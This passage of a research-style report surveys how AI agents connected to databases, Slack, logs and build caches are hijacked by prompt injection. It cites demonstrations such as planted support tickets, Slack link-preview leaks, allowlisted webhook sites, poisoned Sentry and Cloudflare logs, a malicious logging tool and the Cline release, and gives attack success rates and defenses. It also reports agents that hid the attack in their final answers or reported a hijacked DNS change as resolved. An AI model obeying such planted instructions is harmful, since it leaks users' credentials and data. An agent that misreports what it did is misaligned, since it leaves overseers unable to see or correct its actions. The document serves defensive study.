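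Each error reveals very little, and the agent has to guess the value first. That is hard if the value is a long random number, but much easier if it is an email address or comes from a short list of medical conditions. Agents can also make many guesses quickly. A developer can reduce the leak by not using confidential values as unique keys, and by having the tool return the same general error for every failed insertion. The second measure helps only if the agent can't find out in some other way whether the insertion succeeded.

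### What agents are known to have done

The evidence for these behaviors is uneven. Researchers have demonstrated side effects of functions in security tests of real MCP servers, such as Tal's test of ExecuteAutomation's server and Chen's test of Postgres MCP Pro.

The evidence on triggers, cascades, functions that run with their owner's rights and leaks through integrity checks comes from PostgreSQL's manual and its developers' messages. The evidence on webhooks comes from Supabase's documentation. These sources establish how the software behaves, but they describe no incident with an agent and don't indicate how often one might occur. In the PocketOS case of April 2026, an agent's deletion reached the backups, but the case is not evidence of a foreign key deleting rows.

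The lack of a known incident matters less for a cascade than it would for a speculative attack, because PostgreSQL handles a delete command the same way whether it comes from a person, an ordinary program or an agent. It remains unclear how many agents have write access to tables with cascade rules, and how much harm the extra changes would do.

### Remedies and their limits

When an agent only needs to read, a read replica, which is a copy of the database that follows changes to the original, gives strong protection against writes. PostgreSQL's standard form is the hot standby, where the whole server is read-only and no session can turn that off. According to the manual, nothing a user is allowed to do there will run a trigger. Ending the transaction, as Datadog's researchers did with Anthropic's server, would not make the tables writable.

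A replica still holds the same private data as the original, so using one does not prevent leaks. Functions on it may still be able to contact other systems. Its data may also be slightly out of date, which could lead an agent to promise a customer something that has just sold out. Developers should check what kind of replica they have, because PostgreSQL can also copy selected tables to a second server that accepts writes.

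An agent that has to write data needs other measures, such as a role that can call only the functions its job requires. This blocks direct calls to other functions that run with their owner's rights. But PostgreSQL checks permission to call a trigger's function only when someone creates the trigger, so the agent's role can still set off a function it isn't allowed to call. Banning all functions isn't practical, because even simple arithmetic in a query depends on built-in ones.

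The agent's role should also have no permission to create functions or triggers. Otherwise, a manipulated agent could create a trigger that an administrator later sets off. PostgreSQL's *Function Security* warns that functions and triggers let users insert code that others run unintentionally, and calls tight control over who can define them the strongest protection.

A view is a stored query that looks like one table to its users, including agents. It can show an agent only some columns or rows, so it is a good way to limit what the agent reads. It is less helpful for limiting writes, because a change to a simple view changes the underlying table and fires that table's triggers. A view can also have its own triggers. In one of PostgreSQL's examples, deleting a row from a view of employees deletes the employee's record and adds an entry to the audit log.

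Developers can also make an inventory by following the triggers and foreign keys from each table the agent may change. PostgreSQL records these links, but the record is incomplete. According to PostgreSQL's *Dependency Tracking*, it includes the tables a function uses only if the function is written in a particular newer form. The manual's audit triggers can't use that form, so their links to the log tables are missing from the record, and someone has to read the code to find them.

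Reading the code also has limits. In *BUG #8516*, Momjian wrote that PostgreSQL can't follow the whole tree of calls between functions and doesn't try. Fontaine pointed out that a function can assemble a new command while it runs, so no general method can work out in advance everything it might do. An inventory of the database can list each webhook's address but not what happens after the request arrives there, and it goes out of date when someone adds a trigger.

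Developers can supplement the inventory by making each permitted call on a copy of the database, with its webhooks pointed at a test address, and comparing every table before and after. In the shop, this test would reveal all eight changes. But some triggers run only under certain conditions, such as when an order is above a certain value, and a test with a small order would miss their effects.

Database designers can remove some side effects. If a foreign key blocks deletions instead of cascading them, an application must send two commands to delete an order and its items, as the PostgreSQL documentation notes. An agent would then need explicit permission for each command, and its list of permissions would show that it can delete order items. The change could break older programs that rely on the cascade, so it is easier to make in a new database than in one a company has used for years.

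## Ticket replies and link previews that carried data out

In two demonstrations from mid-2025, agents leaked data to an attacker through ordinary tools. One tool queried a database, and the other posted messages in Slack, a workplace chat program.

### A reply in a support ticket

Researchers at General Analysis, an AI security company, tested an agent on a Supabase database that held support tickets and access tokens, which are secret strings that let one program log in to another. In their scenario, a developer connected Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, to the database through Supabase's MCP server and asked the agent to list the latest tickets.

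*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a ticket from an attacker posing as a customer. The ticket contained instructions to read the table of tokens and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. The agent had enough access to do both, and the attacker could then see the tokens by opening the ticket.

The agent connected through the service_role role, which bypasses row-level security and has far more access than listing tickets requires. The security rules still applied to the attacker's account, but they only control which rows a person may see, so they didn't restrict what another program could write into those rows. In Miller and Shapiro's example, Alice passes the password file to Bob in the same way.

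A narrower role would have kept the agent from accessing the tokens, but an agent that can read every ticket and reply to any of them can still copy one customer's messages into another customer's thread.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison uses the case to illustrate the "lethal trifecta", his term for the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. He notes that most attacks of this kind need tools from several servers, but Supabase's server met all three conditions by itself, as GitHub's had before it. The agent could read the attacker's ticket, read the tokens and write the reply by running SQL on one database.

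Willison argues in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, a running collection of similar cases, that the only reliable defense is to remove one of the three conditions. A filter that stops 99% of attacks is not enough, because an attacker will keep trying until one gets through. He thinks the easiest condition to remove is usually the ability to send data out.

A developer can apply this rule without predicting what an attacker will write, which makes it more useful than a list of suspicious phrases. The rule covers only data theft, so an agent that satisfies it may still delete things. It also requires the developer to recognize every way data can leave, and few people would think of a support ticket as one.

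Willison describes an August 2025 demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs that began with an email to a support address. Companies often automatically turn such emails into tickets in Jira, a work-tracking program, so a developer could easily mistake the attacker's ticket for a colleague's. When the developer asked Cursor to look at the ticket, the agent would sometimes find an access token in the company's code and send it to the attacker's website.

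### Supabase's reply

Supabase responded on September 16, 2025, in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*. The company agreed that connecting an agent to a live database without further safeguards could leak data, but wrote that there had been no reported incident of a customer losing data through MCP. This is somewhat reassuring, though any leaks that customers didn't notice would have gone unreported.

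Supabase also denied that MCP bypasses row-level security. It wrote that the database's protections "remain fully enforced", and added that an MCP server may run with higher privileges. Both statements are accurate, but the second explains the leak. PostgreSQL enforced the rules for every role they covered, but this server ran as service_role, which was exempt.

By then Supabase had introduced a read-only mode, a mode that confines the agent to one project, and a way to switch off groups of tools. Willison had pointed out that read-only mode removes one part of the trifecta, since the agent can no longer write the tokens into the ticket. Supabase called prompt injection the main concern even in read-only mode. Both views can be right, because an agent in a code editor often has other tools and may use one of them to send out what it has read.

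Supabase had tried to make agents more resistant to injected instructions. It wrapped query results in warnings not to follow commands inside them, and checked that even weaker models heeded the warnings. It also experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous text. The company concluded that these guardrails were not enough, because they reduced the risk without eliminating it.

Supabase's main advice was "Never connect AI agents directly to production data", meaning the live data of a running service. It said customers should give agents a development database or anonymized records instead. For companies that run the whole system themselves, it suggested the CaMeL design, which separates untrusted text from the model that chooses the actions. It also recommended that a person approve each tool call, but warned that users grow tired of approving them.

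Keeping agents away from live data would have prevented this leak, but the people who most need to do this are the least likely to be able to. Supabase acknowledged that many people who build software mainly by instructing an AI work directly on their live database and have no security team.

Supabase now offers a hosted version of the server and recommends using read-only mode by default, but customers have to turn it on. In this mode, the server runs queries as a read-only PostgreSQL user, so the database itself blocks writes.

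### A link preview in Slack

Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes a flaw in one of Anthropic's reference servers, which let agents read and post messages in Slack. A company could restrict the server to posting in a single private channel. Users might then let the agent post without asking them each time, since the worst outcome appeared to be an unwanted message to colleagues.

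When someone posts a link in Slack, Slack's servers visit the address to build a preview of the page. A web address can include extra text, such as the search terms in the address of a search page, and the site that receives the request can record all of it.

In one of Rehberger's demonstrations, a user asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to summarize a document and post the summary for the team. Instructions in the document led the agent to take a message from another Slack channel, add it to a link to the attacker's website, and post the link in a private channel. Slack's preview service visited the link, which sent the message to the attacker without anyone clicking. In another demonstration, the agent leaked a secret key from a developer's settings file in the same way.

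The agent sent a message to Slack, as it was allowed to, and Slack's servers then contacted the attacker's website using their own internet access. Anyone monitoring the agent's network traffic would have seen only the message to Slack. The agent's permissions didn't apply to Slack's servers, so restricting the agent to one channel didn't limit where the preview service could connect. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the agent had permission to post in one channel but authority to send data to any website.

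A colleague might notice a strange link in the channel, but by then the preview service would probably have visited it.

Rehberger reported the flaw on May 27, 2025. Anthropic archived the Slack server two days later and planned no fix. Developers were still downloading the server more than 14,000 times a week when he published the advisory. NVD's *CVE-2025-34072 Detail* (2025), the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists a severity of 9.3 out of 10. The security company VulnCheck assigned that score, and the agency that runs the database gave none of its own. Rehberger rated the flaw 7.5. No single score fits the flaw well, because the harm depends on what else the agent can read.

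Two lines of code fix this by telling Slack not to create previews for the server's messages. Embrace The Red recommends this as the default for any agent that posts to a chat program.

Willison noted in May 2026 that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, had a similar weakness. It could email its own user without approval, and those emails could leak data, even though emailing the user seems safer than posting in a private channel. An email can include an image stored on another website, and opening the email triggers a request for that image. An attacker could use the image's address to obtain download links for the user's files.

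### How often an agent leaks

Demonstrations show that a leak is possible but not how often an attack works. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how often attacks succeeded against one agent in a closed test. When the user mentioned a web address, the agent's software automatically fetched the page and added its contents to the text the model read, which also included a secret key. The user always asked for a summary, and each malicious page told the agent to send the key to the attacker. In this test, the agent itself made the outside request, using a tool for opening web addresses.

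The researchers put the instructions in one of four parts of the page, sent the agent there directly or through a redirect, and asked for the key whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, making 480 runs. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of them, or 88% (the paper's abstract gives 0.89). It did so in 238 of the 240 runs where they asked for the whole key and 185 of the 240 where they asked for pieces. It never contacted the server in 120 further runs with harmless pages.

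In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer gave no sign of the leak. A safety check of the answer alone would have missed nearly all of them.

Splitting the key can get it past filters that look for a complete secret. The paper's measurements of this are less reliable than its main result. It reports that fragments appeared among the first three requests less often than in the first request alone, which is impossible under its own definition.

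Lan and colleagues then tested defenses on one of the combinations, with 30 runs for each. Without a defense, the agent leaked data in every run. Telling the model never to follow instructions from web pages reduced the leaks to 20 runs. Marking web content as untrusted made no difference alone, and with both measures the agent still leaked data in 17 runs. With an allowlist of web domains, the agent attempted the request in all 30 runs, and the software blocked every request.

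The test was easy for the allowlist to pass, because the researchers deliberately chose an attacker's domain that no sensible list would include. Their results for filters that inspect the outgoing text are harder to interpret. With one such filter on, the agent stopped trying to send the key. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided sending random-looking strings, but they don't explain how information about the filter could have reached it.

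The 88% rate can't be applied to current agents, because the model tested, Qwen2.5-7B, is small (about seven billion parameters) and the researchers made the attack easy. They placed the key directly in the text the model read and gave the model almost no safety instructions. They argue that stronger models could be more vulnerable, because such models use tools more reliably and follow instructions better.

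For simple attacks, the available evidence suggests the opposite. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested four larger models on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, chat and office work. Plainly worded injections succeeded in only 3% to 4% of 949 cases per model, while the study's most effective attack succeeded in 32% to 55%, so wording can matter a great deal. None of the four was a leading model when the paper appeared, and the tasks differed from those in *Silent Egress*, so the two sets of rates aren't directly comparable.

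The small model is better evidence about the software around it than about how larger models behave. Software without a check will send a request written by any model, and a reader can't tell from a harmless-looking answer that the request was sent. The allowlist's effect doesn't depend on the model's size, because the software compares the address with the list without using the model. A larger model changes how often the agent makes the request.

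### Whether the user finds out

The usual measure of prompt injection is the attack success rate, the share of cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's instruction. It doesn't distinguish an agent that tells the user what it did from one that doesn't, so Lee and colleagues split it into an overt success rate, which counts attacks the agent reveals in its final answer, and a covert success rate, which counts the rest.

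*What Did You Do Behind My Back?!*, an earlier version of the study for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, covered three models and reported covert success rates of up to 33.7%. The August 2026 version covered four models, and the highest rate without defenses was 38.5%. A second language model judged whether each answer revealed the attack, and the researchers compared a sample of its judgments with human judgments.

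Two attacks with the same overall success rate can differ greatly in how often the agent conceals them. On Llama 3.3 70B, two methods each succeeded about 32% of the time, but the agent concealed one in under 3% of all cases and the other in about 24%.

An agent can conceal the attack without intending to deceive, because its final answer tends to describe whatever it did last. If the agent carries out the attacker's instruction and then finishes the user's task, it usually reports only the user's task.

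When Lee and colleagues' covert attack succeeded, the agent failed to report it in 47% to 80% of cases, depending on the model. This is lower than the 95% in *Silent Egress*, but both results imply that users can't rely on an agent's answer to tell them that something went wrong. Lee and colleagues looked only at the final answer in a single exchange. A user who watches each tool call, or who later finds an unfamiliar payment, may still discover the attack.

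### Lists of allowed addresses

An allowlist worked perfectly in *Silent Egress*, but the allowlists in several real products included a site an attacker could use. In November 2025, Google released Antigravity, a coding tool whose agent can operate a web browser. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes a test in which a programmer gave the agent an online guide containing hidden instructions. The agent collected passwords and code from the programmer's files, added them to a web address and opened that address in the browser.

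Antigravity had an allowlist for its browser, but the default list included webhook.site, a service where anyone can create an address and read the requests sent to it. Programmers use it to test their software, which may be why it was on the list, but an attacker can use it to collect stolen data. PromptArmor, a security company, accepted Antigravity's recommended settings, and the browser opened a webhook.site address.

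Willison has collected similar failures in other products. The table compares them with Antigravity.

| Product | Address on the list | How an attacker could receive data there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google Antigravity, a coding tool | webhook.site | Create an address and read its log of requests |
| Claude Cowork, Anthropic's office agent | Anthropic's own service for programmers | Have the agent upload files to the attacker's Anthropic account |
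| Superhuman, an email program | A Google domain for documents | Have the program submit data to the attacker's Google Form |
| Salesforce Agentforce, a customer-service agent | A domain that Salesforce had let expire | Register the domain |

An allowlist names a site, but many people can have accounts on the same site. Anthropic's service was a reasonable entry on Claude Cowork's list, but the list did not ensure that files sent there went into the user's account. Google's domain was equally trustworthy in the ordinary sense. Before allowing a site, a developer needs to check whether any of its users can make it store and return data, which is possible on most sites where people can post or upload something.

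The Salesforce case shows that a list can also become unsafe without anyone editing it. Researchers at Noma Security registered the expired domain and received customer data there. Salesforce then corrected its list and added a check on the links its agent generates. Superhuman also fixed its flaw.

A list has no effect on requests it doesn't cover. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes two ways to send data out without using Antigravity's browser. The agent could read web pages with another tool that needed no approval, and its chat window loaded images from outside addresses. Rehberger had reported both flaws in May 2025 to the makers of Windsurf, the product Google based Antigravity on.

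### What Google changed

Google at first responded by warning users about data leaks when they opened Antigravity. It also listed these leaks as known issues it was working to fix, which made researchers' reports of them ineligible for rewards. PromptArmor thought the warning was inadequate because the product encourages users to run several agents in the background.

According to the *Allowlist / Denylist* page of Google's product documentation, users can choose during setup whether to start with the default list, and can edit it later. If the agent tries to open an unlisted site, the user sees a prompt with a button to always allow that site. Google also maintains a list of dangerous sites, which overrides the user's own list.

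It is unclear whether Google ever removed webhook.site from the default list. Agentpedia's unofficial *Antigravity Security Guide* reported in March 2026 that the site was still there and that Google considered the behavior intended. This is weak evidence, but Google does not appear to have announced a removal. Google's introduction to Antigravity 2.0, the later version, shows the program asking for permission before it starts the browser agent. Users can also set allowed and blocked addresses for each project, but the introduction doesn't mention webhook.site.

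Removing the site would not have closed the other routes. In June 2026, Odson and Morris showed in *Faking the Pipeline* that Antigravity could still leak a key through an image in the chat window.

### Checks on the exact address

*Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two problems with relying on a list of trusted sites. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link that begins at a trusted site may end at an attacker's. A strict list also produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

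OpenAI instead checks the exact address. A separate program, with no access to anyone's conversations, builds an index of public web addresses much as a search engine does. An agent may open an address automatically if it is in the index. An address that the agent has just built from a user's private data is very unlikely to be there. When an address is missing from the index, the software either has the agent try another site or shows the user the address with a warning and lets them decide.

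This check would have caught the link in the Antigravity test, even with webhook.site on a list of trusted sites, because the full address contained the programmer's passwords. OpenAI claims only that the check prevents quiet leaks through the address. A page whose address passes may still contain false information or malicious instructions.

OpenAI uses the same system in its Atlas browser and its Deep Research tool, according to its *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*. The system can't always distinguish a leak from a helpful request. OpenAI's help page gives the example of a link to a car search that includes the user's city. The user may want that link, but it also reveals where they live to the search company.

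Anthropic doesn't let the tool that Claude uses to read web pages open an address that the model has put together itself. In the consumer app, the tool could open addresses the user had typed, addresses from search results, and links on pages it had already read. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul got around this restriction. Paul built a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet and persuaded Claude to spell out the user's name by following the links. The site also obtained the user's home city and employer.

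The rule allowed every address that Claude opened. The choice of links carried the information, creating a covert channel that is hard to detect by checking each address separately. Anthropic fixed this by preventing the tool from following links on pages it has read. As a result, Claude can no longer use the tool to go from one page to the next as a person would.

Other products leave more of the decision to the user. Anthropic's browser extension has one mode in which Claude asks before every action and another in which Claude checks its own actions and blocks those it considers unsafe. Cursor asks users to approve each new site. In early 2026 a user reported this as a fault in the forum thread *Web lookups now require authorization per site?*. Someone replied that the approvals were intentional and suggested a setting that runs all browser actions without asking. This supports OpenAI's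 concern about frequent warnings, since the suggested way to avoid them was to give up the protection.

These checks apply when the agent's own software opens an address, so they would not have stopped the Slack leak, in which the agent only posted text and Slack's servers opened the link. The developer of a posting tool has to prevent such leaks separately, by turning off link previews or limiting which sites a message may link to.

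## Logs that agents read and logs that agents fill

Web servers log requests, databases log failed queries, and the programs that run AI agents usually log each tool call, so that people can find out later what the software did. Almost any call an agent makes therefore adds an entry to a log, even if all its tools are read-only. Developers rarely think of this as write access, because the agent never asks for it and the entry seems to have no further effect.

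Outsiders can also write to a company's logs, even without an account at its cloud provider. Shah (2026) points out in *LogJack* that a failing application typically records the error together with the input that caused it. Anyone who can make the application fail can therefore put text of their choice in the log.

People who can read a log often can't read the data behind it. A support engineer with no access to the customer table may see a customer's address in the error log, because the database copied a failed query there. Many companies also send their logs to outside monitoring services, and some let agents read them to diagnose faults. Through logs, an agent can therefore read a stranger's text or expose private data to more people, and a list of the agent's tools shows neither possibility.

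### A key that could only report errors

Sentry is a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. Part of a website's code runs in its visitors' browsers, so the key that code uses to send reports is visible to anyone who looks at the page's source. Sentry's documentation describes this as safe, because the key can only submit reports and can't read anything.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes how an attacker can use such a key to submit a false report containing a command, written in the same style as Sentry's own advice on fixing errors. When a developer asks a coding agent to fix the open errors, the agent reads the report through Sentry's MCP server and runs the command with the developer's access. The attacker can therefore act with the developer's authority by using a key that a reviewer would consider properly restricted.

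According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, the attack succeeded 85% of the time in controlled tests on coding agents that included Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Telling the agents to ignore untrusted data did not stop it. Sentry declined to fix the underlying problem, which it called "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one string.

Tenet presented a wider version, which it calls Ghostjacking, at the hacker conference DEF CON on August 9, 2026. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes attacks through Cloudflare and Datadog as well as Sentry.

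Cloudflare runs a firewall that blocks suspicious requests to a website and logs them. Tenet sent a request that the firewall was sure to block, containing text that looked like a security scanner's report. The firewall blocked the request as intended, which put the text in the log. An agent reviewing the blocked requests took the text for a real finding and responded by changing the company's DNS records, the entries that direct web traffic and email to the right machines. The change could send both to the attacker. The agent then reported the issue as resolved, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*.

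This attack worked 90% of the time against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6. Tenet found at least 48 organizations with a Cloudflare setup that might be susceptible, including six in the Fortune 500.

The Datadog attack resembled the first Sentry one. Tenet found more than 2,700 Datadog keys exposed on websites and used a key of this kind to plant a false alert. Claude Code read the alert, ran the attacker's program and leaked the developer's cloud credentials.

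These counts measure different things. The 48 organizations had connected an agent to Cloudflare in a particular way. An exposed Datadog or Sentry key shows only that an outsider could plant a report, not that an agent reads the reports or can run commands. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* begins with the claim that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. Its closest figures are the shares that use Cloudflare (42%) and Datadog (48%), and using either service doesn't by itself make a company vulnerable.

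Tenet also has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells protection against misbehaving agents. SiliconANGLE (2026) covered the startup's launch on June 17, eight days after Tenet published the first Sentry attack. Tenet told SC Media that the "real fix" is to control an agent's behavior as it runs. This interest is a reason to be careful with the 90% figure, which the press accounts report without the number of attempts, but it doesn't make the demonstrations wrong.

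Tenet says the three platforms acknowledge that they can't prevent the pattern on their side. Apart from Sentry's own reply in June, the source for this is Tenet's summary of their position. The claim is plausible because an error tracker has to accept reports from strangers' browsers, and a firewall log is useful only if it records what the firewall blocked. The platforms could label text from outsiders, but an agent might ignore the label.

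### LogJack's test of eight models

Shah, an independent researcher, tested eight models on April 9 and 10, 2026. LogJack has 42 sample records of five types, including application logs, error reports and the output of automated software builds. An injected command appears in 32 of the records, and the other 10 are harmless. Each model acted as a debugging agent that could read the records and issue commands, which the test software intercepted and did not run. Shah tested each model on every record five times under each of three sets of instructions, for 160 trials with injected commands per model under each set.

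The first three columns of figures in the table come from trials in which the agent's instructions allowed it to investigate and fix problems. The last column comes from trials in which its instructions were to report its findings and not fix anything.

| Model | Issued the injected command exactly | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command after a harmless log | Issued the injected command exactly when told not to fix anything |
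| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Llama's 44% involved no attacker. To test whether a model would repeat steps it read about, some of the harmless records describe incidents that engineers had already resolved and the steps they took. An agent that repeats those steps can damage a working system.

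Recognizing an attack did not always prevent harm. Sonnet 4.6 identified the injection in 115 of its 160 trials, but issued a dangerous command of its own in 31. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed a suspicious web address in an injected command, removed it, and issued the rest of the command, which would have changed a setting on a live system.

The wording of an injection also affected whether it worked. GPT-4o resisted a crude injection in all five trials, but it followed a command that cited a made-up company procedure in all five trials with another record. Devstral's stated reason for issuing one injected command was that the solution was documented in the logs.

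### Why the same model scored 0% and 90%

Sonnet 4.6 never issued LogJack's injected commands, yet Tenet's attack on it succeeded nine times out of ten. Several differences between the tests could explain this.

LogJack's main measure counts a trial only if the agent's first dangerous command matches the injected one word for word. The test software usually ended a trial at the first dangerous command, so if Sonnet 4.6 began with a command of its own, the test could not show whether it would have issued the attacker's command next. Sonnet 4.6 issued dangerous commands in 19.4% of trials with an attack and in none with harmless logs, so the attacker's text probably influenced those trials. Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often without an attack as with one, so the same comparison is weaker evidence that the attacker's text influenced it.

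Shah also wrote the 32 injections in advance and gave the same ones to every model. Tenet needed only one text that worked on one setup. It also demonstrated that an attacker can use one AI agent to write an attack on another, and learn from each refusal what wording the target would accept. SecurityWeek doesn't connect that experiment to the 90% figure, but the experiment shows why tests with a fixed set of texts may underestimate a persistent attacker.

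The agents also differed. Claude Code is a commercial product with its own long instructions, and Tenet tested it with a real service. Shah's agent had a prompt of a few sentences and a set of simulated commands.

Neither test shows which of these differences mattered most. Tenet's 90% is the success rate of one attack against one setup, so it is weak evidence about other attacks. LogJack's 0% is a poor reason to give broad access to an agent that reads logs. Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so neither figure measures the best agents of late 2026.

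### A logging tool that belonged to an attacker

An agent can also leak data by writing to a log. *Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack in which a user has connected an agent to two MCP servers, one needed for the task and one run by an attacker. The attacker's server offers a tool for saving logs. The description of another tool on that server instructs the agent to save a log of its work before it answers, and presents this as routine. If the agent complies, it sends the attacker the user's request, the other server's name and response, and its own answer.

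The attacker never gains access to the other server. The agent is allowed to read from one server and call the tool on the other, and it carries the data between them itself.

Hu and colleagues tested four models with five servers, on 555 tasks such as managing code on GitHub and handling invoices in PayPal. GPT-5 failed to make valid calls to two of the servers, which left 18 combinations of model and server. Across these, the agent made the extra call in 63% to 100% of runs, and when it did, it recorded 77% to 96% of the requested fields correctly. In 16 of the 18, the share of tasks the agent completed changed by less than seven percentage points, so a user who looked only at the results would have had little reason for suspicion.

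GPT-5 was the main exception. It made the extra call in every run with three of the servers, but its completion rate on the GitHub tasks fell from 72% to 51%, a drop that a regular user might well notice. The attack also worked in Cursor with GPT-5.1 and in Anthropic's desktop app with Sonnet 4.5, though Hu and colleagues tried only one configuration of each.

The defenses, all tested with GPT-4o on the GitHub tasks, did little. The agent made the extra call in 63% of runs without a defense and in 55% to 60% with each of three defenses. One detector accepted all 100 malicious tool descriptions. Another flagged 91 of them, but it also flagged 136 of 159 harmless descriptions, which are full of instructions too.

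### Credentials in a build log

In the Log-To-Leak test, the attacker had to persuade someone to install a server, but in a public case from April 2026, a log that strangers could read was enough.

Claude Code Security Review is an Anthropic agent that checks proposed changes to a program for security flaws. It runs on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs, which keeps a log of each job. SecurityWeek reported that an attacker's instructions in the title of a proposed change could lead the agent to collect credentials from the machine it was running on and reveal them in its published review or the job's log.

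The agent didn't need a tool for contacting the attacker, because the attacker could read the result in these logs, which on a public project are generally open to anyone with a GitHub account. In an account reposted by ThreatCluster, Aonan Guan, who found the flaw, says of the log that "nobody checks these, but an attacker would".

Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity, blocked one system command and added security advice to the documentation. It replied that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University then tested the same kind of attack on other companies' agents, including one from Google, which revealed a secret key.

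### Protecting logs while keeping them useful

Redaction, which removes sensitive text before software stores a log entry, works best for text with a recognizable form, such as access keys. It can miss a key that an agent has encoded or split into pieces. It would also miss much of the data stolen in Log-To-Leak, which was ordinary questions and answers. To protect credentials, it is safer to run the agent on a machine that doesn't hold them.

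Redacting outsiders' text in logs would keep planted instructions away from agents, but an analyst investigating an attack needs to see exactly what the attacker sent. A company can keep the full text for people and show agents only selected fields, such as the time and the rule that blocked the request. The agents would then be less useful for the investigation.

Companies can also separate the agents that read a log from the agents that act on it. Shah recommends least privilege here too, since an agent that can only read logs can't run an attacker's program. Tenet's last Sentry demonstration shows how this separation can fail. Seer, Sentry's own AI agent for analyzing errors, read the false report and presented the attacker's fix as its own conclusion. Cursor, which could run commands, accepted the conclusion and ran the attacker's program. The separation would have worked only if Cursor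 had treated Seer's analysis as no more trustworthy than the report itself.

Developers have to know which records outsiders can influence before they can treat log text as untrusted. IANS Research's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) lists sources besides error trackers, including fraud alerts, mailboxes for reporting phishing, and suppliers' bulletins.

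Filters don't reliably recognize the dangerous text. Shah ran three of them on LogJack's 32 injections. Two caught one each, and Google's caught none, though all three caught the same commands when they appeared outside a log. Timestamps and service names apparently made the commands look like normal operations. An instruction not to carry out fixes worked much better, as the table shows, but it is unsuitable for agents that are supposed to repair things.

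The remaining defense is to check what the agent does. Tenet released a free tool for Cursor and Claude Code that blocks outside network access by default and asks a person to approve each command. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Tenet says the network block alone stops the attacker's download and the data leak. That claim fits the attacks that ran a program, but the block alone would not have protected the Cloudflare customer's domain, because the agent changed the DNS records through Cloudflare's own service, which it had to be able to reach. Requiring approval for DNS changes would have given someone a chance to stop the change. But the repair would have looked sensible and had a log entry to support it, so the approval request should also show that the entry's text came from a blocked visitor.

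Hu and colleagues propose a similar check for the opposite direction. The software that runs the agent, rather than a tool's description, would decide whether a call may move data from one server to another. They didn't test this.

Logging less would reduce both risks, but it would also make agents harder to supervise. In the studies by Lan and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues, agents often did not mention an attack in their final answers, and Tenet's Cloudflare agent reported success after handing over the domain. A record of the tool calls would show what happened. Hu and colleagues note that an ordered log of tool calls can reveal an extra call even when the final answer is correct. The software that runs the tools should write this record, because an agent that keeps its own log can leave things out.

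A complete record contains whatever private data the agent handled, so it needs at least as much protection as the original data. Hu and colleagues left the raw records of their experiments out of their public release because the records might have exposed credentials. A company can store the contents of calls where only a few supervisors can read them, and let other staff see which tools ran and when.

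An agent's log contains any text an attacker planted. If a company uses a second model to review the log, that model reads the same text and may follow any instructions in it. The reviewing model should therefore have no tools except one for raising an alarm. The planted text could still stop it from raising the alarm, so people need to check a sample of the tool calls it does not flag.

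## Shared caches and the Cline release of February 2026

Agents can write to shared caches as well as to logs. Software projects often keep parts of programs in a cache, so someone who alters an entry may change what another program runs.

On February 17, 2026, an unknown person published an unauthorized version of Cline, an open-source AI coding tool with more than five million installations. Eight days earlier, the security researcher Adnan Khan had described how an attacker could get Cline's publishing credentials through an agent that sorted incoming bug reports. The agent didn't have the credentials, but it shared a cache with a job that had them.

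### Narrow credentials and broad tools

Cline's developers work on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue (a public bug report or request). On December 21, 2025, they added a job that started Anthropic's Claude whenever someone opened an issue, so that the agent could analyze and answer it. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the job could read the project's code and write to issues but couldn't change the code. It had a key for using Claude but no credentials for publishing Cline.

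The agent's tools were much broader. In *Clinejection*, Khan lists tools for editing files, fetching web pages and running shell commands, which can start any program on the machine. The job also copied each issue's title into Claude's instructions, so an attacker could put a prompt injection in the title to make the agent run a program. Khan tried this on his own copy of the project, and Claude complied every time, though he doesn't say how many attempts he made.

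Judging by the job's credentials alone, one would have expected, at worst, unwanted comments on issues and a stolen Claude API key.

### How one job could reach another

The agent ran on GitHub Actions, which gives each project a cache so that its jobs don't have to download the same libraries every time. Jobs that run on a project's default branch, its main line of code, share one part of this cache. Khan explains that any of these jobs can write to it, even if the job's configuration never mentions caching. Willison (2026), in his own *Clinejection*, attributes the exposure to both jobs using the same name for their saved libraries. By Khan's and Cline's accounts, however, the shared cache was enough to create the exposure, so removing caching from the agent's job would not have prevented it.

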